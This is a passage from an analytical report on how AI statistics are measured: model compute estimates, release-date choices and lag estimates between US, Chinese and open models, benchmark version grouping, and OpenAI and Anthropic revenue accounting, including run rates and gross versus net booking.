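People can also lose track of a figure that does have a source. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research tools, includes the claim that DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.6 million and took "2,788M" chip-hours. A human annotator marked the claim as right. An AI fact-checker noticed that the hours were a thousand times too high, but it also wrongly described the $5.6 million as a community estimate that DeepSeek had not reported. The final judgement matched the AI's verdict and did not correct the error about the source. At $2 per chip-hour,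 the claimed hours would cost $5.6 billion, a calculation that would have exposed the error in the hours.

The dispute over cost matters little for a dataset of training compute, because the chip-hours are a good record of the final run whatever the earlier research cost. The scope of the dollar figure does matter to anyone who uses it to estimate how much a new company would need to spend to develop a similar model.

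### What developers disclose

Outsiders would need fewer estimates if developers published more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly assessment of AI developers, gives companies an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. It found that training compute is among the subjects companies disclose least about, along with training data and the use and effects of their models after release.

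The 18-point fall does not by itself show that companies became more secretive. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and assessed some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Harder indicators or less open newcomers could lower the average even if no company had withdrawn any information. Separating these effects would require scores for the same companies on the same indicators in both years.

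Companies tend to publish the results of tests of their models' abilities and risks, though often without enough detail for others to reproduce the tests. They disclose training compute less often, so Epoch AI sometimes has to infer it from benchmark scores.

### Recording a guess or leaving a gap

Some researchers leave a value blank when they have no source for it. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, has a size column that is left blank "rather than guessed" for the GPT-4, Claude and Gemini families. Readers can't mistake a blank for a measurement or copy it into another table as one. However, most of the blanks are for leading closed models, so the table has the same bias as charts of model size.

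It is also hard to leave a value blank when an analysis needs a number. *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* lists the size of GPT-4o as "Unknown" in a table and notes that no reliable estimates exist, but for a chart it uses the best estimates available from Wikipedia, two news sites and Reddit. The chart has size on one axis, so a model of unknown size had to be given a guessed value or left out.

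Leaving a model out of a growth-rate estimate has the same effect as guessing that it lies exactly on the trend line fitted to the other models, because adding a point on that line does not move it. A guess therefore gives a better growth rate only if it is closer to the true value, as a ratio, than the trend's prediction for the model's date.

Suppose a dataset has five yearly records. The first four grow 4x a year, and the fifth, a closed model, is three times the value that trend predicts. A least-squares fit gives growth of 5.0x a year with the model's true value and 4x a year without the model. A guess that is wrong by a factor of 2 gives 4.3x or 5.7x, which is closer to the correct result than leaving the model out. Published sizes of GPT-4o differ by a factor of nine, and a guess that is too high by that much gives 7.7x, which is much worse than leaving the model out.

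Epoch AI records guesses and labels them. Its entry for GLM-4 (0520), a 2024 model from the Chinese company Zhipu, is an unusually candid example. The developers had reported ten trillion training tokens but no size. The person who filled in the record found a speculative estimate of 200 billion parameters with no source, considered it plausible, and calculated

6 × 200 × 10⁹ × 10 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

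Epoch AI explains all this in its notes, so a reader can trace the figure back to the point where the evidence ends. But it marks the record "Likely", which allows for an error of a factor of 10, while unsourced sizes for GPT-4 Turbo differ by a factor of 26. "Speculative" would have been safer. The estimate also puts the model just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but a size below 167 billion parameters would have put it under the threshold.

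For a large dataset, recording labelled guesses is still better than leaving blanks, because users can examine the guesses and, as in the Epoch AI database, filter them out. Readers can't filter a table in a paper, and MEDEC's warning was in a paragraph below its list, so people could copy the numbers without it. Printing "100–400 billion" for GPT-4o, the range implied by Erdil's factor of 2, would have included the uncertainty in the figure.

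## Release dates and model versions

A trend line needs one date for each model, but most models have several. These include the dates when the developer finishes training, lets its staff use the model, announces it, publishes a paper, gives selected customers access and opens it to everyone, though not always in that order. An open-weight model also has the date when its weights first become available for anyone to download. The first and last of these dates can be more than six months apart.

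### Three releases and their dates

OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 but released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. For its reasoning model o3, the known delay was between the announcement on 20 December 2024 and the release on 16 April 2025. The model's test scores had changed by then.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but only to selected organisations. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) uses an earlier date, 24 February, when Anthropic's staff gained access to a version of the model. That date comes from the model's system card, its safety documentation. On 9 June Anthropic released another model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone.

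| | GPT-4 | o3 | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | By August 2022 | – | – | – |
| Staff access | – | – | 24 February 2026 | – |
| Announcement | 14 March 2023 | 20 December 2024 | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| Restricted release | – | – | 7 April 2026 | – |
| General release | 14 March 2023 | 16 April 2025 | – | 9 June 2026 |

Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are different models, and scaling01 suspects that Fable 5 is a smaller one distilled from Mythos Preview. However, their scores are close on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Fable 5 scores 160, and scaling01 converts Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview to about 161. Anthropic's staff therefore had access to a model this capable 105 days before the public did.

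### The dates that datasets use

Epoch AI's models database has a single field, "publication date", for the day of a model's publication, announcement or release. For o3, the field gives the date of its December announcement. For Mistral 7B, it gives the date of the paper, 10 October 2023, although Mistral AI had released the model on 27 September.

If Epoch AI knows only the month of a release, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. A year-only date can therefore be off by six months, in which time a quantity that grows 5x a year grows by a factor of 2.2. But the true dates fall on both sides of 1 July, so these errors should have little effect on the slope of a trend.

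Stanford HAI's charts of parameters and compute presumably inherit these dates. METR plots time horizons against release dates. For benchmark results, Epoch AI has a second field for the release date of the exact version it tested. Its chart of the ECI frontier places o3 at 16 April 2025. A researcher who takes compute from one table and scores from the other can get two dates for o3, 117 days apart.

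### How a date changes a level or a growth rate

If a quantity doubles every T months, moving a model's date by Δ months changes its level relative to the trend by a factor of

2^(Δ/T)

Suppose time horizons double every four months, the approximate rate that scaling01 gives, and a new model with a 16-hour horizon is exactly on the trend at its release. Four months earlier, the trend was at 8 hours. If the developer already had the model then, its horizon was twice what the trend predicted for that date. At the same rate, o3's delay corresponds to a factor of 1.9, and the 105 days between Mythos Preview's first known use and Fable 5's release correspond to a factor of 1.8.

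A fixed delay between finishing a model and releasing it does not affect the measured growth rate. If every developer waits four months, the whole trend line moves four months to the right.

A growing delay between a model's development and its release makes progress look slower when measured by release dates. Suppose ability doubles every four months and the delay rises from zero to four months over two years. Developers achieve six doublings in 24 months, but the releases span 28 months, so the measured doubling time is 4.7 months. If the delay instead falls from four months to zero, the releases span only 20 months and the measured doubling time is 3.3 months.

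Delays before release have not been constant. GPT-4 and Mythos Preview came out about 37 months apart, but their earliest known dates are about 42 months apart. If a line through the two release dates showed a doubling every 4.0 months, using the earliest known dates instead would lengthen the doubling time to 4.6 months and lower growth from 8x to 6.1x a year. The true correction is probably smaller, because Anthropic must have finished most of Mythos Preview's training before its staff could use it. Nobody can make this correction for a whole series of models, since developers rarely publish the date training ended.

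### How far Chinese and open models trail

Estimates of how many months one group of models trails another also depend on release dates. scaling01 distinguishes two kinds of lag. A backward-looking lag is the time since the leaders reached the followers' current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the followers will need to reach the leaders' current level, so it requires a forecast. Most published figures are backward-looking.

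In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the open model with the highest ECI score and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it beats the leading model in at least 5% of simulations that resample the benchmark scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

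The average score difference of 8 points supports the longer figure. Epoch AI found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months. But the conversion depends on the pace. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, 14 points above Fable 5's score five months earlier. At that pace, 8 points would take only about three months.

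Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American models by an average of seven months between 2023 and early 2026, with a range of four to 14 months. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

Government institutes have measured the lag with their own tests. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared only publicly released models and put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the lag was about two months. CAISI's eight-month figure is the better guide to general ability because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to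 6 months behind on public ones.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking skills. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it performed like Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The lag between release dates was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

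Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI varied most for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Before its announcement in July 2026, US officials and AI companies had relied on estimates of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Afterwards, Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the lag was six months, and at least four.

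The choice of test explains much of this disagreement. Using Artificial Analysis' index, scaling01 estimated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months for Kimi K3. That index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and Kimi K3 is strong at both.

Lags in training compute are longer. With data from January 2025, Epoch AI found that compute for the largest Chinese language models was growing 2.9x a year, compared with 4.8x elsewhere. At 2.9x a year, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the level others already had. Using a different trend line reduced this estimate to 1.5 years, a bigger change than most corrections to release dates would make.

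### The same lags under other date rules

Let L be the lag between two models' release dates. If the leading developer held its model for a months between the end of training and release, and the following developer held its model for b months, the lag between the ends of training is

L + a − b

Equal delays cancel out. The lag is longer by this measure only if the leading developer waited longer.

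| Comparison | Date in the original estimate | Lag in months | Other date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Chinese model to pass GPT-4 | GPT-4's release | 14 | End of GPT-4's training | 21 |
| Chinese models behind o3 on 1 January 2026 | o3's release | 8.5 | o3's announcement | 12.4 |
| Kimi K3 behind GPT-5.3 Codex | Kimi K3's launch | 5.3 | Planned release of its weights | 5.7 |
| Forecast for matching Mythos Preview | Restricted release | 11.0 | Staff access | 12.4 |
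| Forecast for matching Mythos Preview | Restricted release | 11.0 | Fable 5's general release | 8.9 |

The first two rows show the largest possible effect because they change only the American date, and the Chinese developers must also have held their models for some time before release. The average since 2023 would change much less than the lag behind o3, because that lag affects only the last part of the series.

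*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 16 July as the model's release date and 27 July as the deadline for releasing the weights. The later date is the one that matters to anyone who wants to run Kimi K3 on their own computers.

The last two rows use scaling01's forecast that Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's score on 7 March 2027. The lag changes by 3.5 months depending on the starting date, while the forecast's 90% interval, from late December to mid-June, is almost six months wide.

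The forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* shows how easily people confuse the lag between public releases with the lag between the models developers have internally. It begins with the claim that the gap is under two months, because Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on one index. A reply puts the true gap at about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February and Moonshot had probably finished its model only a couple of weeks before release.

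Mythos was far better than Kimi K2.6, so its date can't be used to determine when American models first reached Kimi K2.6's level. It is relevant only to the forward-looking lag. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November 2025, five months before Kimi K2.6 came out. The reply's figure is therefore close to the backward-looking lag, although its argument doesn't establish that.

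The thread's guess about Moonshot helps with the formula. If American developers typically hold a model for six weeks, as Anthropic did between staff access and restricted release, and Chinese developers hold theirs for two weeks, then a four-month lag between releases becomes a lag of about five months between the dates staff got access. Both delays are very uncertain, since the six-week figure comes from a single model and the two-week figure is a guess.

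The right date depends on the question. Customers need the general release date, while a study of how AI speeds up a developer's own research needs the date of first internal use. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can download a model with the same abilities. That period begins when defenders first get access, which for Mythos Preview was at its restricted release.

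No choice of date can show what would happen if American developers slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that Chinese models get some of their ability from American ones, for example through distillation. An American slowdown could therefore slow Chinese developers too.

### What counts as one model

Dataset builders also have to decide which versions of a model share a record. Epoch AI's models database uses the model's best-known name as its key, so each name can appear only once. Its benchmark data have separate rows for dated snapshots (fixed versions with a date in the name), for different amounts of reasoning, and for different companies that host the same open weights. Epoch AI then groups these rows and estimates one ECI score for each group.

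All the reasoning settings of GPT-5.5, from none to the maximum, share a score of 158.2, while GPT-5.5 Pro has its own score of 159.4. Epoch AI can change how it groups versions. In its table from early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro shared a score with GPT-5.2, and the July and September 2025 versions of Kimi K2 shared another. By May, Epoch AI had given each of these four versions its own score. The scores within each pair differ by less than a point, but the split added two models to the count without any new release.

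Larger errors arise when a table combines a new version's score with the original model's date. Epoch AI's score of 130.8 for Alibaba's Qwen Plus comes from a version released in April 2025, but the publication date in the same row is February 2024. A chart that used publication dates would show Qwen Plus scoring higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) more than four months before Anthropic released that model. Plotting each score at its version's release date avoids the problem.

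Some dates are wrong. One row of the early 2026 table gives September 2024 for a version of Kimi K2 that Moonshot released in September 2025. With a score of 140.4, it would have been well ahead of every American model in September 2024. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American, so the mistake cannot have affected its lag estimate. The same table dates Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to February 2024, a year too early, and the wrong year also appears in the model's name. For a quantity that doubles every four months, a one-year error in the date is equivalent to an eightfold error in the quantity.

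Separating versions can also inflate a frontier chart, because the chart uses the highest score. The March, May and June 2025 previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro score 144.0, 142.6 and 146.2, with overlapping confidence intervals. If all three had the same true ability and independent errors, the highest score would on average be about 1.3 points too high, or about five weeks of progress at 14 points a year. Merging the previews would avoid this error but hide any real improvement between them.

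Even one model version can produce different results at different settings. According to thezvi, all of Kimi K3's benchmark scores came from runs at maximum reasoning effort, which typically used many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did in similar tests. Comparing such scores can make the lag look shorter than it would be at equal effort. CAISI reduced this problem by controlling token budgets across its benchmarks.

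Developers can also change the model behind a name without changing the name. DeepSeek's online service first used "deepseek-reasoner" for DeepSeek-R1 and later for newer models, and Epoch AI's row under that name is for DeepSeek-V3.2. If an early score was recorded only under the service name, readers cannot tell from the name which model was tested. Dated snapshots reduce this risk for closed models. As AISI notes, the provider of an open-weight model cannot change a copy that a user has downloaded, so another researcher can test exactly the same model years later.

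## Company revenue

Revenue measures what customers pay for AI models, and forecasters treat its growth as evidence of how useful the models have become. You and Bye (2026) report in the Epoch AI article *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to make up most of the market for the leading models. But the two companies' figures can cover different periods and include different shares of what a customer pays. In October 2026 the press cut its figure for OpenAI's annualised revenue from about $70 billion to $50 billion, although OpenAI's sales had not fallen.

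### Three measures of revenue

Recognised revenue is what a company books for a completed period under accounting rules. It is booked as the company delivers the service, which may be long after the customer signs a contract. Investor-research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue it had yet to recognise at the end of September 2026. When Anthropic recognises that revenue depends partly on how much customers use its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026).

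Run rate, or annualised revenue, is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* reports that OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13. Anthropic does the same for API sales, in which customers pay for what they use, and adds subscriptions separately:

run rate = 13 × (usage sales in the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription revenue)

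The developer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes the same formula for Anthropic from a Reuters column, which attributes it to an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

Multiplying 28 days of usage revenue by 13 covers 364 days, and every 28-day period contains four weekends, when business use probably falls. Multiplying by 12 would give a result 8% too low. If Anthropic used calendar months instead, its usage revenue would appear to drop by 10% from January to February even if daily sales were constant. Twelve is the right multiplier for subscriptions because subscribers pay the same fee in a short month as in a long one.

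Annual recurring revenue includes only revenue that a company expects to repeat, and leaves out one-off sales. Epoch AI's companies database includes reports of both recurring revenue and run rate, and Epoch thinks the two are probably similar for most AI companies. That is true only if usage-based sales count as recurring. According to Sacra, Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue from usage and 21% from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that much of the company's revenue comes without a long-term commitment from the customer. Under a strict definition that excludes usage-based sales, Anthropic's recurring revenue could be about a fifth of its run rate. People use the abbreviation "ARR" for both measures, which makes them easy to confuse.

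Epoch AI also calculates some annualised figures from quarterly revenue. Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four gives the average annualised rate over the quarter, which for a steadily growing company is roughly its rate at mid-quarter. Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $11.555 billion, which annualises to $46 billion. This is consistent with the run rate for May, which *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) reports passed $47 billion. By the end of July the run rate was $65 billion. Dating the $46 billion to 30 June would put it almost a fifth below a straight line between the May and July run rates.

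### From run rate to a year's revenue

Suppose that a company's run rate grows exponentially over a year, from R₀ to R₁, at a continuous rate g = ln(R₁/R₀). The year's revenue is the area under the curve:

revenue = ∫₀¹ R₀eᵍᵗ dt = R₀ × (eᵍ − 1)/g = R₁ × (1 − e⁻ᵍ)/g

For a company that doubles in a year, that year's revenue is 72% of the year-end run rate. The share is 61% for a company that triples and 40% for one that grows ninefold. Comparing one company's run rate with another's recognised revenue therefore favours the first company, especially if that company is growing fast.

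Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, according to You and Bye. With g = ln 9 = 2.197, the formula gives

9 × (1 − 1/9) / 2.197 = $3.64 billion

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports the company's actual 2025 revenue as $4.585 billion, 26% more than the formula predicts. A company files this document with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public.

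| Quarter of 2025 | Smooth exponential ($ billion) | Recognised revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Third | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Fourth | 1.73 | 2.04 |
| Year | 3.64 | 4.59 |

Anthropic's revenue was more than a third above the smooth curve in the second and third quarters, but only 13% above it in the first and 18% in the fourth. The company grew faster than the curve early in the year and slower later. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* puts the run rate at $4 billion in July 2025, when the curve rises from $3.0 billion to $3.6 billion.

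The measurement window explains another part of the difference. A 28-day average describes sales about 14 days before the window ends, and sales that grow ninefold a year rise by 9% in 14 days. Allowing for this raises the prediction to about $4.0 billion and removes a third of the error.

The formula was more accurate for 2024. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* gives run rates of $87 million in January and $1 billion at the end of the year, which imply revenue of $374 million. The S-1 figure was $386 million, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The 14-day allowance raises the prediction to about $410 million, which is 6% too high. The formula is accurate enough to detect a run rate mistaken for a year's revenue, but it can't replace the accounts, because annual revenue also depends on how the run rate changed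 between the two dates.

Someone who confuses run rate with annual revenue could also misjudge whether a developer is above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's and New York's laws. Anthropic ended 2024 with a run rate of $1 billion, but its revenue for the year was below $500 million.

The two measures also give different growth rates. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold during 2025, while its recognised revenue was 11.9 times the 2024 figure. Both figures are correct, but the revenue figure compares the averages of two full years, so it includes much of the growth during 2024, when the run rate rose more than elevenfold.

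### Gross and net booking

When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the provider keeps part of the payment. A developer that books the sale gross records the whole payment as revenue and the provider's share as an expense, while one that books it net records only the share it receives.

If a customer pays $100 through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue, as the accounting professor Francine McKenna told Mills (2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI receives 20% of such a payment and records only that, according to Albergotti (2026, *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it*, Semafor). The developer's share varies between partnerships, so the first column below assumes 80% and the second uses OpenAI's 20%.

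| For a $100 purchase | Developer keeps 80% | Developer keeps 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue if booked gross | $100 | $100 |
| Provider's share, booked as an expense | $80 less than revenue: $20 | $20 less than revenue: $80 |
| Revenue if booked net | $80 | $20 |
| Left for the developer's other costs, either way | $80 | $20 |

The choice of method changes the developer's revenue by a factor of 1.25 in the first case and 5 in the second, but does not change its profit. The same accounting choice can therefore affect one company's revenue much more than another's.

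Under US accounting rules, the choice depends on whether the developer is the principal or the agent in the sale. McKenna explains in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* that the test concerns who controls the customer relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal, while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. McKenna adds that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC.

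OpenAI's revenue figure is only partly net. The Decoder reported in early 2026 that OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue and states its revenue before deducting that payment. For a direct sale of $100, OpenAI therefore records $100 and keeps $80.

### The October 2026 correction

In September 2026 Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors it was approaching $50 billion. Mills attributed the difference that day to investors wanting to compare OpenAI with Anthropic on equal terms, for which someone had "grossed up" OpenAI's revenue by adding the part of partner sales that OpenAI does not receive. Reporters then published the higher figure without that explanation.

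The $70 billion was a reasonable answer to the investors' question. The error came from comparing it with OpenAI's earlier figures, which were net. In mid-August, Lipschultz and Metz had put OpenAI's run rate at over $40 billion. A rise to $70 billion by the end of September would have meant growth of 75% in about six weeks. With the corrected figure, growth was about 25%.

Epoch AI now has a record named "OpenAI September 50B", with an as-of date of 30 September and a confidence label of "Likely". In the notes, Epoch AI explains that the Financial Times report supersedes the earlier figures of "nearing" and "about" $70 billion, and why those were higher. The record's report date, 8 September, is a month too early. Epoch AI lists no field for gross or net booking in its revenue reports, so anyone who downloads the data to fit a trend has to read the notes to find out which method each figure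 follows.

Technology shares fell on the day of the report. The Nasdaq lost 1.25% in its worst day since mid-August, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8%, Oracle 5.5% and Nvidia 2.9%. The market had already opened lower, so the report can't have caused the whole decline. Still, suppliers' shareholders had some reason to care, because Oracle has contracts with OpenAI worth billions of dollars and OpenAI can't use the money Microsoft keeps to pay for them.

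Wheatley gives OpenAI's earlier figure as $68 billion and says it was widely reported two months before, which would be August. The $68 billion figure is almost certainly a mistake. The August article that Wheatley links to has a headline about OpenAI falling further behind Anthropic, but Anthropic's run rate was then $65 billion, so OpenAI would have been ahead at $68 billion.

### How much the method matters

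In April 2026, Albergotti reported that OpenAI would add up to $8 billion to its annualised revenue if it counted partner sales gross. OpenAI's run rate was then about $25 billion and Anthropic's about $30 billion, so Anthropic led on the reported figures. If both had booked gross, OpenAI would have led by about $33 billion to $30 billion.

The same $8 billion figure appears in an OpenAI memo for a different adjustment, so it is easy to misuse. Subtracting it to put Anthropic's revenue on a net basis would cut that revenue by about 27%, which is probably too large a cut given Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic lists its cloud partners' shares of revenue under sales and marketing costs, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Its total expense for sales, marketing and partnerships, which also includes advertising and other marketing costs, was $3.17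 billion in the first half of 2026, or 19.5% of revenue, according to Franzen's account of the S-1.

In September, a source familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios a much lower estimate, saying that net booking would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%. For the first half of 2026, that would be $1.0 billion to $1.6 billion, or between a third and a half of the expense for sales, marketing and partnerships, so the estimate is at least compatible with the accounts.

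Axios concluded that accounting could not explain the whole gap between Anthropic's $65 billion and OpenAI's $40 billion. Converting Anthropic's figure to a net basis would still leave it about $19 billion to $21 billion ahead. But the October correction shows that the size of the gap depends heavily on which company's figure one converts. OpenAI's gross figure was about 1.4 times its net figure. Applying that ratio to OpenAI's $40 billion gives $56 billion, which reduces the gap from $25 billion to $9 billion.

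The two conversions differ so much because OpenAI receives only a small part of each partner sale. If it still kept 20% in September and Azure accounted for the whole adjustment, customer spending through Azure was $25 billion, of which OpenAI booked $5 billion and the adjustment added the other $20 billion. Gross figures are better for estimating how much customers spend on each company's models, while net figures are better for estimating how much money a developer has for chips and staff. For OpenAI, the second estimate also requires deducting Microsoft's share of direct sales.

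### Anthropic's filing and the earlier press figures

Anthropic's leaked quarterly revenue figures turned out to be accurate, although Albergotti had warned that leaked figures rarely match the numbers companies publish when they go public. The company filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Earlier figures ($ billion) | Filing ($ billion) |
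|---|---|---|
| First | 4.8, then 4.73 | 4.731 |
| Second | 10.9 (projection), then above 11.5 | 11.555 |
| Third | 16.8 | 16.956 |

In each of the top two rows, the first figure comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a compilation of press reports made before the filing, and the second comes from documents that Lipschultz and Metz described in August. The third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which took it from Bloomberg. The projection was 6% too low, and no other figure was off by more than 2%.

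This is weaker support for other leaks than it may seem. The August figures came from documents that Anthropic was showing prospective investors shortly before the filing, so they probably drew on the same accounts. OpenAI's $70 billion also came from information shared with investors, but it had been adjusted for a special purpose. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the filing's quarterly figures for 2026 are themselves unaudited.

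Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, gives first-half revenue as roughly 13.5 times the $1.2 billion of a year earlier. This is slightly below the 1,300% increase in the filing, which is a factor of 14.0. The difference comes from rounding, since the unrounded 2025 figure was $1.163 billion.

Recognised revenue can also show changes that run rates alone would not. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, which implies revenue of about $5.5 billion for that month. Revenue for the whole quarter was $16.956 billion, which leaves about $11.4 billion for August and September, an annualised rate of about $68 billion. Anthropic's sales therefore seem to have grown very little in those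 two months.

Anthropic's revenue run rate then rose sharply. The November amendment left the run rate as of 31 October blank. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that a later filing gave it as $81 billion and described a surge within a single month. On a chart with only the July and October run rates, a straight line between them would suggest steady growth of about 8% a month.

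Revenue growth can also understate growth in use. Nolan reports from the filing that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. Some customers probably used the models more because of the lower prices, so the true effect is uncertain.

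### Combined totals

Anthropic's growth came partly from overtaking OpenAI, a problem that adding the two companies' revenue together avoids. You and Bye estimate that combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, a pace of 7.5x a year. The August total consists of Anthropic's $65 billion, which is booked gross, and OpenAI's $40 billion, which books sales through cloud platforms net. You and Bye note this difference in a footnote but do not adjust for it.

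A rough adjustment puts both companies on the same basis. The table below either reduces Anthropic's revenue by 8%, the middle of the 6–10% range, or multiplies OpenAI's by 1.4, the ratio from the October correction. This assumes that both adjustments stayed constant during the year.

| | Start of 2026 ($ billion) | August 2026 ($ billion) | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 30 | 105 | 7.5x |
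| Partner sales net for both | 29 | 100 | 7.2x |
| Partner sales gross for both | 38 | 121 | 6.3x |

The reported total is in the middle of the range, but its growth rate is the highest of the three. Anthropic's share of the reported total rose from 30% to 62% over the period, so a growing part of the total was gross revenue. The error from mixing gross and net revenue therefore changed over the period, even if neither company changed its accounting. This error is small compared with the growth, and on all three measures combined revenue grew faster in 2026 than the 4.7x that You and Bye calculate for 2025. Using a consistent measure for 2025 would also change that year's growth rate slightly, but it would not reverse the comparison unless the ratio between OpenAI's gross and net revenue had changed a great deal.

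The errors matter even less for long extrapolations. You and Bye calculate that if combined revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach the size of the current world economy in about six years, though they call this very naive. Starting from $121 billion instead of $105 billion would bring the date forward by about a month and a half. Whether growth will continue at that pace is a far larger uncertainty. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have caused a temporary surge, as ChatGPT's launch did in 2023.

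Adding cloud providers' revenue to the total would count some customer spending twice. If Anthropic books a $100 sale gross and the cloud provider books its $20 share, the two companies report $120 of revenue from $100 of customer spending. The same happens if Microsoft books $100 for an Azure sale and OpenAI books $20. Estimates for the whole industry therefore have to remove the duplicates. Exponential View, a research group that You and Bye cite, did this and estimated that generative AI had about $175 billion in annualised revenue as of June 2026.

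### Forecasts scored on revenue

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

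The superforecasters' estimate was too low under any of these definitions. Cutting Anthropic's $65 billion by 10%, the top of the reported range, would reduce Todd's total to $93.5 billion, still above the forecast with five months left. At growth of 7.5x a year, using a fully net total instead of the reported one delays the crossing of any threshold by about nine days, while using a fully gross total brings it forward by less than a month.

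Accounting alone could have determined whether a closer forecast was right. Suppose someone had predicted that combined annualised revenue would exceed $135 billion at the end of September 2026. Anthropic's run rate was then probably between $68 billion, its average for August and September, and the $81 billion it reached in October. Adding the $70 billion that the press was reporting for OpenAI gives $138 billion to $151 billion, which makes the forecast right. Using the corrected $50 billion for OpenAI lowers the total to $118 billion to $131 billion, which makes it wrong. Confusing run rate with recognised revenue would cause a much larger error, since Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, less than half its run rate at the end of that period.

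## Benchmark scores

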